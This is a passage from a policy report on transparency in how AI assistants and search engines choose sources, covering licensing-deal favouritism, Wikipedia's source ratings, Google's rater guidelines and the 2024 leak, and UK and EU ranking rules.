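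### Licensing deals and hidden favour

In *Monetization Risks in AI Systems*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) told the European Commission that a provider could sell influence over answers by auctioning places among the pages its assistant retrieves. The assistant would then use the paid pages to write an ordinary-looking answer with no visible advertisement. They asked that companies disclose any paid information used in retrieval. They had not found any provider doing this, but in small tests of Microsoft's Copilot, its linked sources differed from Bing's search results and they could not work out why.

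Licensing contracts may influence which sources an assistant cites. *Revealed* (IPPR, 2026) reports on a test of four AI tools with 100 news questions. The Guardian, which has a contract with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4%, GB News in 3%, The Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most widely used news source, but Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of questions and Perplexity for 36%.

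The BBC is absent from ChatGPT's sources because it blocks AI crawlers, and OpenAI told City AM that it respects that choice (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). A published blocklist would therefore not include the BBC. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. It says it obeys such blocks itself but also works with outside crawling companies, whose contracts it has since tightened (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*).

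The Guardian's lead is harder to explain. A contract with OpenAI can't be the whole reason, because Tobitt reports that The Guardian was also Gemini's most-cited outlet, accounting for 37% of Gemini's links to publishers and 27% of ChatGPT's. The test was also small. IPPR asked each question, written by Claude, once in October and November 2025, and it warns that the sources these tools cite "can change overnight".

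Better evidence of favouritism comes from Minici and colleagues, who listed 68 outlets with public OpenAI partnerships and compared how prominently each system featured them. GPT-4o-Mini ranked the partners higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its results. The outlets' general popularity cannot explain the difference, because the comparison used the same outlets for every system. The result is also compatible with the discovery that ChatGPT has no closed tier for licensed publishers, because partners can be featured more prominently without having special access to the index.

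Even so, the finding does not establish that OpenAI boosts its partners. A contract also gives OpenAI access to an outlet's pages. When outlets without contracts block its crawler, partners make up a larger share of the pages left to rank, so even a neutral ranking would show them more often.

Advocates can reasonably argue that publishing weights would let outsiders test whether contracts affect ranking, by comparing a provider's partners with similar outlets that have no contract. A provider could address the concern more directly by stating whether contracts affect ranking, but outsiders would have to take that statement on trust. The test would require the weights as well as the outlets' names, since a high rank alone would not show whether an outlet had paid for it.

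Political favour can be harder to find on a list, as Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump showed.

IPPR asks for standardised "nutrition labels" on AI news answers, not for source lists or weights. Tobitt explains that the labels would tell users how the tool selects sources and give them more choice about the answers they receive. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, adds that a label could show what kinds of sources an answer relies on, including whether they are public broadcasters. Such a label might show a reader that an answer drew on three newspapers and the BBC, but it would not explain to the Telegraph why ChatGPT cites the paper so rarely.

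IPPR also wants collective licensing agreements that cover a wide range of publishers. Small and local outlets are the least likely to have their own contracts, so if contracts do bring prominence, collective agreements would help these outlets even if no one published the rules for choosing sources.

### The demand from American conservatives

The America First Policy Institute makes a similar complaint from the other side of politics in *AI Transparency*. Former officials of the first Trump administration founded the institute, which regards AI as a new way for technology companies to control information. Part of its evidence is the claim that right-leaning outlets receive less than 1% of AI-generated news citations. In Yang's figures, their share is below 1% for OpenAI and Google and slightly above 1% for Perplexity.

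The institute says that government should not tell companies what values to build into their models, but that "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set". It asks Congress to make the largest developers publish:

- a "system specification", which would set out a model's training objectives, intended values, policies for different kinds of content, known limitations and changes made after initial training;
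- safety plans, including measures to protect children;
- evaluation methods and results, including tests of ideological neutrality;
- reports of critical safety and security incidents.

It also says that transparency should extend to the sources of training data, but it does not ask companies to disclose the sites an assistant retrieves from, the sites it excludes or the weights it applies. A written preference for certain newspapers might count as a policy for a kind of content, but the institute doesn't say so. The two think tanks, one on the left and one on the right, therefore agree that companies should reveal more of the choices that shape an answer, but neither has endorsed publishing source lists.

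The America First Policy Institute expects disclosure to work partly through the market, as people leave a product whose politics they dislike. The evidence for this is discouraging. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one. Neither the political lean nor the quality of the cited outlets significantly affected the choice, and users mainly preferred longer answers. Few users would read a list of several thousand sites, but users might care more if journalists or rival companies told them about a bias.

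### Wikipedia's public list

For publishers, the strongest argument for disclosure is that they can't contest a hidden rule. They can sometimes contest the results instead, as the BBC did when it threatened to sue Perplexity over its use of BBC articles without having seen any source policy. But a small outlet that never appears in an assistant's answers doesn't know whether to fix its website, seek a contract or appeal against a mistake. A published list would at least narrow the possibilities.

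Wikipedia shows how a public list can work. Since 2018, its volunteer editors have kept a table of the sources they argue about most often. They rate each as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and can also "deprecate" a source, meaning editors should generally not use it. Once editors deprecate or blacklist a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it falls by more than two thirds.

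According to a 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, editors generally expect at least two significant past discussions of a source, or one formal "request for comment" on a public noticeboard, before adding an entry. An editor therefore cannot add one simply because they dislike a newspaper. The entry may only summarise those discussions, and anyone with a new argument must first make it on the noticeboard, where others can answer it.

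Each entry in the perennial sources list links to the debates behind it, so people can find mistakes in the process as well as in the verdict. In 2019, editors deprecated 112 Ukraine, a news outlet, along with a group of other sources associated with Russian disinformation. According to the list, someone pointed out a year later that the original debate had never discussed 112 Ukraine specifically. Editors debated it again and settled on "generally unreliable".

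Ratings can also vary by subject and date. Editors considered Fox News generally reliable in 2010, then lowered its rating for politics and science in stages, without changing the rating of its local affiliates. They divide the technology site CNET into three periods, with the lowest rating for the period after it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. A single weight for cnet.com would lose that information.

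Public ratings also expose disagreement about what counts as reliable. Minici and colleagues found Claude's sources slightly less factual than those of Google News when they used grades from Media Bias/Fact Check. When they used Wikipedia's ratings instead, Claude and the other two models all scored as more reliable than Google News. Yang used ratings that classify Healthline, a health website that Google's models cited often, as high quality, but Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted it for publishing misinformation. If Google published a source list, doctors could see whether it treats Healthline as reliable and dispute that judgment.

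A company's circumstances differ from Wikipedia's, however. Wikipedia's list of perennial sources covers only sources that people dispute, and its editors can make exceptions article by article. One editor complained on the list's talk page that it had become a list of "approved and unapproved sources", which was not its purpose. An assistant's rules may cover every site in its index, and software applies them to millions of answers without anyone considering exceptions. Wikipedia's editors also check one another's citations by hand, which limits what a spammer gains from knowing the ratings, whereas a provider has no equivalent check on each answer.

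The most useful part of Wikipedia's system, and the hardest for a company to copy, is the debate that comes before each rating. The rating summarises that debate, so an outlet that objects can see the reasons and reply to them. A provider that published its existing list would reveal ratings without any such debate, and perhaps without any reasons.

A provider such as OpenAI or Google also could not disclaim responsibility for a source list its own staff had written, as Wikipedia's host can for ratings made by Wikipedia's editors. In 2024, after a two-month discussion among about 120 editors, Wikipedia downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, as a source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in how the community classifies sources.

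## The case for publishing standards but not lists

Since 2013, Google has published the Search Quality Rater Guidelines, the manual used by the people who grade its search results, but not a list of the sites it favours. Those who want AI providers to do the same argue that publishers would learn what kind of page an assistant should prefer, and critics could hold the provider to its stated standards, without spammers getting a list of approved sites to target.

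The argument depends on how closely such a manual matches the system it guides, and Google's has been public long enough to check.

### What the raters do

Google's *General Guidelines* (September 2025) teaches raters two main tasks: judging the quality of a web page regardless of any search, and judging how well a result meets the need behind a particular search.

Google has said that more than 10,000 raters around the world do this work, and outside firms employ them. They often do side-by-side tests, in which a rater sees results for the same search from the current version of Google and from a version with a proposed change, and assesses the pages in each set. The ratings help Google decide whether the change is an improvement. Google made more than 4,800 changes to Search in a single year.

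Google uses the ratings to measure how well its search engine is working, and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results when it improves the system. A rating does not change the position of the rated page. Google tells raters that it could not rank pages this way because people could never rate every page on the web. Raters therefore influence ranking only indirectly, through changes to the system that also affect many pages they have never seen.

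Suppose Google tests a change that favours hospital websites in searches about medicines, and raters prefer the new results on average. Google adopts the change, and a maternity charity with an excellent page on antidepressants drops from third place to twelfth. The manual would help the charity understand why Google liked the change, but not why its own page fell.

### Trust, expertise and risky topics

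Google asks raters to consider four qualities, which it shortens to E-E-A-T:

- Experience is first-hand knowledge of the subject, such as having used the product under review.
- Expertise is the knowledge or skill that the subject requires.
- Authoritativeness is being known as a go-to source. For passport renewal, that is the official government page.
- Trust is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

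Trust matters most in Google's guidelines for raters, and experience, expertise and authoritativeness help a rater assess it. Google gives the example of a financial scam, which is untrustworthy even if its author is a highly experienced and expert scammer.

Google applies a stricter standard to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could harm society or people's health, finances or safety. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly belong in this category, a weather forecast may, and a list of music award winners does not. When in doubt, raters ask whether a careful person would turn to experts to prevent harm or be content to ask friends.

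Amateurs can still write good pages about risky topics. Google says people who have struggled to sleep during pregnancy can offer valuable tips on arranging pillows, but it leaves it to experts to say which sleep medications are safe. By the same reasoning, a forum thread where women describe taking sertraline while pregnant could rate well, but a statement that the drug is safe would have to come from an expert. Medical pages must also reflect well-established consensus to earn a high rating for usefulness, unless the searcher clearly wants an alternative view.

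Google does not require raters to have medical training. It asks for ordinary experience of using the web, thorough knowledge of the manual, and practice. Raters therefore have to judge expertise largely by reputation. They search for what independent sources say about a site, and Google recommends Wikipedia, news articles and the views of professional societies. For a newspaper, prestigious awards are strong evidence of a good reputation. This method favours established institutions, although Google tells raters not to treat a lack of reputation information about a small website as a sign of low quality.

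### One search on two scales

The page-quality scale has five named grades, from Lowest to Highest, with half-steps between them. The usefulness scale, called Needs Met, runs from Fails to Meet, through Slightly, Moderately and Highly Meets, to Fully Meets. For most searches, Highly Meets is the best rating possible.

One of Google's examples is a search for "symptoms of dehydration". A rater who opens one of the results first asks what the page is for and whether it is deceptive or harmful. If it is either, it is rated Lowest. The topic affects health, so the stricter standard applies. The rater then looks for who wrote the page and what others say about the site. In Google's example, the page shows no evidence of medical expertise and is not trustworthy, so its quality is poor. It also rates poorly on Needs Met. The article is on the right subject, but Google considers it unhelpful because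 the information could mislead or harm the reader.

Google sets this page beside a better one, and adds a case in which the two scales disagree.

| Search | Result | Needs Met | Page quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of dehydration | Article with no sign of medical expertise | Unhelpful | Not trustworthy |
| Symptoms of dehydration | Page on a highly authoritative medical site | Very helpful | Very trustworthy |
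| How many octaves on a guitar | Short answer giving the figure for a piano, with a link to a good page about pianos | Fails to Meet | Medium+ to High |

The guitar example is the most relevant to AI assistants. An assistant can cite an excellent page and still draw the wrong answer from it, so a standard that covered only source quality would not address this kind of error.

### From leaked manual to public document

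Google originally tried to keep the manual confidential, but it leaked repeatedly. Schwartz, in *Google Publishes Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For First Time*, lists leaks in 2008 and 2012, among others, and Search Engine Roundtable reported in an October 2011 headline that the guidelines had "Leaked, Again".

In 2013 Google released a 43-page public version of its search quality rating guidelines. Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* compared it line by line with the latest leaked 161-page copy and counted at least 34 changes. Google acknowledged in the preface that it had shortened the text, calling the public document a "Cliff's Notes" version, after the American study guides.

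Google mainly cut specifics. It removed two entire parts, about 50 pages in all, which explained how to judge a page's quality and a site's reputation and gave rated examples. It also removed many charts that matched real web addresses with ratings such as "vital" and "useless". In one deleted passage, Google told raters that Answers.com was not a low-quality site, even though it copied material from Wikipedia. Search Engine Land guessed that Google did not want such an endorsement to spread, but also suggested that it may have dropped examples because web pages change. Google also cut some practical tests for spam, including a keyboard shortcut that reveals hidden text.

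The abridged version therefore left out most of what a publisher would need to predict a rating. Readers learn little from a phrase like "high quality" until they see which pages Google thinks deserve it, but each named example is also a public judgment of somebody's business.

Google published the full manual, then 160 pages long, in November 2015. In a table on reputation in the current edition, Google names the four sites with good reputations, including those of the Cleveland Clinic and The Christian Science Monitor. It describes the three with bad reputations only in general terms, such as a site selling "products related to eyewear". An AI provider could likewise show how it applies its criteria without publishing a blocklist.

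Google said it released the manual to be transparent about how it works and to help site owners understand what it looks for. Search Engine Roundtable attributes the release to the leaks. Both explanations may be true, and the leaks are a good argument for publication. While the manual was officially secret, search marketers passed copies around, and small publishers who did not follow the trade press were the least likely to know about it.

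The manual grew from 170 to 181 pages in January 2025, mainly to bring its lowest ratings into line with Google's spam policy, and to 182 that September. The September edition began naming elections and voting among the civic topics that need special care. Google told Search Engine Land that this edition made "no change to our rating guidance". A public log at the end of the manual summarises the previous two years' changes, so readers can at least ask why Google altered a definition. TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026*, a guide for site owners, still treats the 182-page edition as current.

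### What publishers and critics gain

A publisher can act on much of the manual. For example, Google tells raters that a health page may deserve the lowest grade if its site gives no information about who is responsible for it. A clinic that reads this can name its doctors and explain how it checks its leaflets, which would help patients even if the clinic's search ranking did not change. If the clinic learned only that Google gave its domain a weight of 0.7, it would not know what to improve.

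Publishing standards gives critics a text they can quote back at the company. In July 2019 Genius Media, which runs a song lyrics website and had accused Google of taking its content, attached the 2019 edition of Google's manual to a written statement for a US House antitrust subcommittee. A complainant could also hold Google to its instructions that raters disregard their own political views, check government websites for harmful content like any others, and not mark a page down merely for carrying advertisements. An outlet that thinks prize juries or Wikipedia's editors are biased can object to the criterion itself, because Google has said that it relies on them as evidence of reputation.

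The manual could also help researchers. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to more low-credibility sources than ordinary Google results did, but Google can dispute an outside definition of credibility more easily than its own. Researchers could train people with the manual and have them grade both the pages that AI Overviews cite and those in ordinary results. Their grades would differ somewhat from those of Google's raters, since the manual leaves a lot to judgment, but Google would find it hard to explain away a large gap between the two sets of pages. Researchers can't run this test on a provider that says only that it looks for reliable information.

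Google loses little by publishing the manual. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* explains that Google guards information about ranking to stop bad actors from manipulating results and to keep its advantage over rivals. The manual contains no weights or formula, so a competitor could not use it to rebuild the search engine. A spammer can learn from it that health pages need named experts, and may invent some, but would not learn which sites Google already favours.

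### An aim, and the system behind it

In May 2026 John Mueller, who speaks for Google to site owners, wrote that the company's guidelines are insightful but "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable added that they are a guide to the pages Google *wants* to rank. Critics of standards disclosure can accept both statements and still object that publishing an aim is much easier than publishing an account of what the system does.

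An accident in 2024 let outsiders compare the two. Between 27 March and 7 May, internal documentation for Google's search systems was publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub. Erfan Azimi, a search marketer, showed it to Rand Fishkin, the founder of one of the best-known companies in the trade. Fishkin's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (SparkToro, 2024) describes more than 2,500 pages listing 14,014 attributes, or fields in which Google's systems can store information. Two former Google employees told Fishkin that the documentation looked genuine, and Google later confirmed that it was.

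Two of the fields concerned Covid and elections, subjects on which people worry most about hidden lists. Mezha.Media, a Ukrainian technology site, names them as `isCovidLocalAuthority` and `isElectionAuthority` and calls them a kind of whitelist. Azimi had separately told Fishkin that Google used whitelists to decide which sites could appear high in results about Covid, and which to show or demote for elections.

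The field names are consistent with Azimi's claim but do not prove it. Each entry in the Google documentation gives a field's name, its data type and sometimes a short description. A field for marking election authorities shows that Google's engineers created a way to record that status. It does not show which sites were marked, who chose them or what advantage they received. Fishkin himself noted that the documents do not prove which fields the ranking systems use. Several entries are labelled "deprecated", meaning that engineers should no longer rely on them.

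Google declined to explain what the leaked documents meant, so outsiders had to guess, as they did with ChatGPT's labrador label. In MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context*, a spokesperson said that people should not draw conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information" and that Google was protecting its results from manipulation.

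If Google did use the election field in ranking, it had an allowlist that the manual did not disclose, though the list would not have contradicted the manual. Google tells raters that a topic's official source, if it has one, is often the most trustworthy, and marking election offices as authorities would be a sensible way to apply that. A careful reader of the manual could have predicted that Google would favour official sources on voting, but could not have known whether Google had made a list or what was on it. Few people would object to a list of election offices, but many would object if it also included newspapers and campaign groups.

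The leak also raised questions about whether popularity affects ranking. Google's representatives had repeatedly denied that clicks do, yet the documentation has fields for "good" and "bad" clicks and for how long a visitor stays on a page. According to Rappler, the documentation also suggested that Google collects and may use data from its Chrome browser, which the company had said played no part in ranking. In the manual, by contrast, Google tells raters that a site's traffic figures are not evidence of its reputation and can be ignored.

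This difference may be deliberate. If Google's systems use clicks, raters who also rewarded popularity would be a poor check on those systems, because they would tend to approve whatever the systems already did. The separation makes sense for testing, but it makes the manual a misleading guide for publishers. A small site could meet every criterion in the manual's 182 pages and remain hard to find in search results because too few people click on it.

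Disclosing standards helps most when people dispute the criteria, such as whether a forum should ever count as a good source on medicines. It helps much less when someone accepts the criteria but suspects the company of applying them unfairly, which is what most complaints about AI assistants from publishers and politicians allege. The Telegraph, which ChatGPT rarely cited in IPPR's test, would learn little from a statement that OpenAI values accurate journalism.

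### Guidelines for an assistant

Google already publishes a small part of what an assistant's guidelines would contain. Haynes (2025), a search consultant, found that the September 2025 edition of Google's rater manual added three examples in which raters grade an AI Overview. One slightly meets the searcher's need and the other two fail to. The explanations in those sections cover whether an answer is correct, complete and relevant. One result fails because it credits the invention of stairs to a man named Werner Bösendörfer in 1948. None of the explanations covers whether an AI answer cited the right pages.

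OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages about their search features don't explain how a grader can recognise a good set of sources.

A manual for grading an assistant's sources could borrow Google's treatment of trust and risky topics almost unchanged, but it would also have to cover matters that arise less often in a list of links:

- When the assistant should search at all. A grader should mark down an answer about current prescribing advice that relies on what the model learned in training.
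- How to treat an official source with an interest in the answer. The maker of sertraline is an authority on its contents but has a stake in whether people think it safe.
- How wide a range of sources an answer needs. Google asks for a variety of websites and perspectives when a question has no single right answer. An assistant that cites three pages has far less room for variety than a page of search results.
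- Whether each cited page supports the sentence beside it.
- Whether graders know which publishers have contracts with the provider, and whether a contract may affect the grade.

The provider would also need to publish worked examples, since readers could learn little from the criteria alone in Google's 2013 version. An example on sertraline might give the question, the pages the assistant retrieved, the ones it cited and the reasons for the grade. Critics would probably learn more about what a provider considers reliable from ten such examples on contested subjects, including elections and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, than from another fifty pages of definitions. People would also argue about the examples, which may be one reason for a provider not to publish them.

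A provider should also say how it uses the grades. Google can truthfully tell a site owner that no rater's score changes a page's position. An AI company may not be able to say the same, because companies train models on judgments of the models' answers. If graders consistently reward answers that cite government agencies, and the company trains on those grades, the model may learn to prefer agencies even though no one has written an allowlist. The grading manual would then influence the assistant's behaviour, so publishing it would reveal more about the assistant than Google's manual reveals about Search.

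## The case for confidential inspection by regulators and auditors

The Telegraph cannot tell from published standards whether ChatGPT applies them fairly to its articles, but someone with access to the system could. Supporters of confidential inspection want that person to be a regulator, an auditor or an approved researcher who is bound to secrecy. The public would get a general account of how the provider chooses sources, and the inspector would see the actual rules, including any named sites and weights.

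Auditors already inspect company accounts confidentially, reading ledgers that shareholders never see. Confidential inspection of ranking rules appeals to people who think that publishing the rules would help spammers but who don't want to take the provider's word for what they are. Publishers have their own reason to want an inspector. In *Fair Ranking CR*, a submission to the UK's competition regulator, the News Media Association, the trade body for British newspapers, argued that publishers who cannot test a ranking against clear standards "may reasonably fear discrimination or distortion", even without direct evidence.

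Britain and the European Union have both put versions of this position into law, alongside some duties to inform the public.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the public gets | What inspectors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK fair ranking requirement | Google's search engine, including AI Overviews and AI Mode | An account of how ranking works, and notice of important changes | Regular reports with internal documents |
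| UK publisher requirement | Google's search engine and its other generative AI, including Gemini | An account of how Google's AI uses and credits web pages | Regular reports, and whatever Google omits from the public account for commercial reasons |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large | Edited risk assessments and audit reports | Data, explanations of algorithms and a yearly audit |
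| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | Search engines of any size | The main ranking factors and their relative importance | No routine inspection |

### Britain's rules for Google

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. On 17 June 2026 it imposed a fair ranking requirement through its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, both on the ordinary results page and in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's fact sheet *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The rule does not cover the Gemini app, which the CMA treats as a service outside search.

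Google must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has any other contract with it, has kept its pages out of Google's AI or has exercised legal rights against it. It must also judge its own services by the same criteria as other companies' services, except for up to six months while it tests a new feature. The ban on considering contracts directly addresses the suspicion about licensing deals, but it binds only Google. If it covered ChatGPT, it would bar OpenAI from boosting The Guardian because of their contract.

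Google must publicly explain how it ranks results, in enough detail for publishers to understand its decisions and spot possible discrimination, and must announce important changes in advance. Publishers get at least 30 business days' notice if they can do something to avoid or reduce a change's effect on their ranking. They get 15 business days if they can't, but the change may shift rankings significantly and Google can explain it.

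The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains its decision, includes examples of both. Google's policy against "back button hijacking", where sites interfere with the browser's back button, would have required 30 days' notice because site owners can remove the offending code. The introduction of BERT, a language model that Google began using in 2019 to interpret searches, would have required 15 days' notice. No publisher could have adjusted its pages to suit BERT in that time.

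#### What Google wanted to keep secret

Google objected to much of this during the CMA's consultation. Its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) repeats the company's usual concerns about manipulation and rivals, and adds that the system is too complex and changes too often for detailed disclosure to be practical.

Google's main example of manipulation involves PageRank, which rates a website partly by the number and quality of links from other sites. Because PageRank is widely known, some site owners buy links. Google therefore uses further signals to detect bought links and demote the sites that benefit, and it argues that these signals work only while they are secret. It asked for an exemption covering any information that could lead to manipulation.

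Google also objected to a draft that would have required it to identify publishers that a change was likely to affect. If a change was aimed at spam, naming those publishers would label them as spammers, and they might sue for defamation. A provider asked to publish its blocklist could make the same objection.

The regulator accepted most of these arguments. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google must announce the aim of a change to its key ranking criteria, but not the "proxy signals" behind it, which are measurable stand-ins for quality, such as links. It need only describe the types of publisher affected, and only where possible. It can leave out anything that could lead to manipulation. It can also leave out commercial information if disclosing it would significantly harm its business, but it must then tell the CMA what it withheld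 and why.

The last condition is a clear case of confidential inspection, since the regulator learns what the public does not. Oddly, the CMA did not attach the same condition to information withheld to prevent manipulation. Google therefore first decides what would help spammers, and the regulator has to know enough to question that decision. How much publication would actually help spammers is a separate question. These exceptions apply to announcements of changes, not to the standing account of how ranking works, so publishers may still press for more detail in that account.

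#### Exclusions and complaints

Publishers have the strongest rights when Google's staff act against them manually. The owner of a manually penalised site can ask for reconsideration, and the CMA expects a substantive reply within 14 business days except in unusual cases. If Google has manually removed the site from its index, Google must also offer a way to settle the dispute outside its normal complaints process. The owner of a blocked site would gain more from these rights than from seeing the site named on a public list.

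A site demoted by software has much weaker rights. Its owner can tell Google that an announced change is distorting a market, and if at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days, Google must pass their comments to the CMA. But this process excludes complaints solely about one publisher's ranking relative to another's. The maternity charity demoted by a change favouring hospitals could not use it to regain its old position.

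#### What the regulator will see

Google must send the regulator a compliance report every six months for the first year and then annually, with the first due on 17 January 2027. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026), each report must include supporting data, internal documents and enough explanation for the regulator to verify that Google has complied. A named officer at Google must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate.

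The report must also describe the ranking changes that Google decided were not important enough to announce, with a brief reason. This may be the most useful item, because a company could otherwise avoid the notice rules by calling every change minor. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or an edited version of each report.

#### The rule about publishers' content

On 3 June, two weeks before the fair ranking requirement, the CMA imposed another requirement on how Google's AI uses web pages. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which has the same title as the fair ranking notice but is a separate document, requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from both training and grounding, in search and in services such as Gemini. Google may not get around a refusal by acquiring the same pages from someone else. According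 to another fact sheet, the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply and three more months to build a control for individual pages.

The publisher requirement goes further on citations than the fair ranking requirement does. According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google should publish an account of how it decides which content to credit in its AI features and how it checks that the credits are accurate. It must also give each publisher figures for how often its pages appear in those features and how often people click on them. A publisher could then see a sudden fall in citations as it happened, instead of inferring it from a fall in visitors.

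Google can again omit commercially harmful information if it tells the regulator. The CMA added that information is not harmful to Google's business merely because Google has never disclosed it before, or because publishers who read it might opt out.

Google may not punish a publisher for opting out, for example by lowering its ordinary search ranking. The CMA's rule depends on intent. Google may not keep a ranking signal meant to demote sites that opt out, but the CMA accepts that opting out could have indirect effects on ranking that Google cannot control. The News Media Association had wanted the fair ranking requirement to cover effects as well as intentions. A rule based on intent strengthens the case for inspectors, because outsiders could measure whether sites that opted out had fallen in the rankings, but only someone with access to Google's internal documents could tell whether Google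 intended it.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The EU prescribes less than Britain about how companies rank, but its rules apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online services. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU.

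Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, "not the part that talks". Being labelled a platform would have given OpenAI some protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure where the boundary lies. They note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The boundary matters more for the choice between searching and answering from memory, which the model makes before any search begins, than for ranking and citation, which are clearly part of search.

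#### Which duties cover search engines

Article 27 of the Act requires online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of the systems that recommend content, and why some count for more than others. This is the Act's plainest duty on ranking, but it does not apply to search engines, which are a separate category in the Act. Article 38 does include very large search engines, but it adds only that a service with a recommender system must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

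By calling ChatGPT a search engine, the Commission therefore spared OpenAI a public explanation that Reddit, which it designated as a platform on the same day, has to give. What OpenAI must reveal about its choice of sources goes to inspectors first:

- Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before it introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on them. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that media pluralism is one of the named risks, so the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility.
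- Under Article 37, OpenAI must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises.
- Under Article 40, the Commission or the regulator in the provider's home country can require an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms.

The Commission could use Article 40 to ask what ChatGPT's hidden `sources_and_filters_prompt` is for, which Mohanadasan could only guess.

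The public will have to wait for most of this information. A provider has up to three months after receiving its audit report to publish the report and its risk assessment, and it can remove confidential information from both. The first services the EU designated had to comply from August 2023, and their first assessments and audits became public in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment and audit would appear in spring 2028.

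The Act also has no rule against favouring business partners. OpenAI has to consider whether ChatGPT's citations harm media pluralism and take reasonable steps if they do, but a modest boost for The Guardian and Le Monde might still be allowed. Of the two companies, therefore, only Google is barred from favouring its partners, while the best evidence of such favouring, from Minici and colleagues, concerns OpenAI.

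#### Researchers as inspectors

Article 40 also lets approved researchers request data that a company does not publish. They apply to a national regulator, which in OpenAI's case should be Ireland's media regulator, because OpenAI's EU company is in Dublin. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks or the steps a company takes against them, and they must publish their results free of charge.

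The commercial condition would exclude nearly everyone who has studied ChatGPT's pipelines so far, including Resoneo and Mohanadasan. A university team could ask for the figures these researchers tried to estimate, such as the share of results that came from labrador for each account type. OpenAI could object that the request threatened its security or trade secrets, but it would have to propose another way to provide the data.

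According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, is already testing this kind of access by investigating whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. Zhou and colleagues had to estimate such clicks without this access.

Unvetted researchers, including those at non-profit groups, have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. It is unclear whether that right would have covered the `result_source` label, which was sent to users' browsers but not shown on their screens.

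### The older duty to explain ranking

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, a less well-known law, fills part of the gap that Article 27 leaves. It has applied since July 2020 and protects businesses that depend on online services to reach consumers. Article 5 requires a search engine to publish an up-to-date description, in plain language, of the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. If sites can pay to improve their ranking, the search engine must explain how. If it removes a website or changes its ranking in a specific case because of a third party's complaint, it must let the site's owner inspect the complaint.

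The regulation applies to search engines of any size. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, which closely resembles the definition the Commission has now applied to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT is a search engine under both laws, OpenAI's public explanation looks inadequate because it omits how much each factor counts. But the rule on payment may not cover licensing deals, since it was written for sites that pay the search engine, and OpenAI pays the publishers.

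Article 5 also exempts search engines from disclosing their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. This exception for manipulation is narrower than the one in Britain's new rule, which covers anything that *could* lead to manipulation.

Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, including the duty on search engines to explain how they work. At a February 2026 meeting summarised in the CMA's *Search SMS* (2026), a business complained that Google was not complying. The CMA, the country's main competition regulator, replied that it could not say whether Google was, even though the duty had applied for more than five years. Publishing a description is of limited use if nobody has the job of comparing it with the system.

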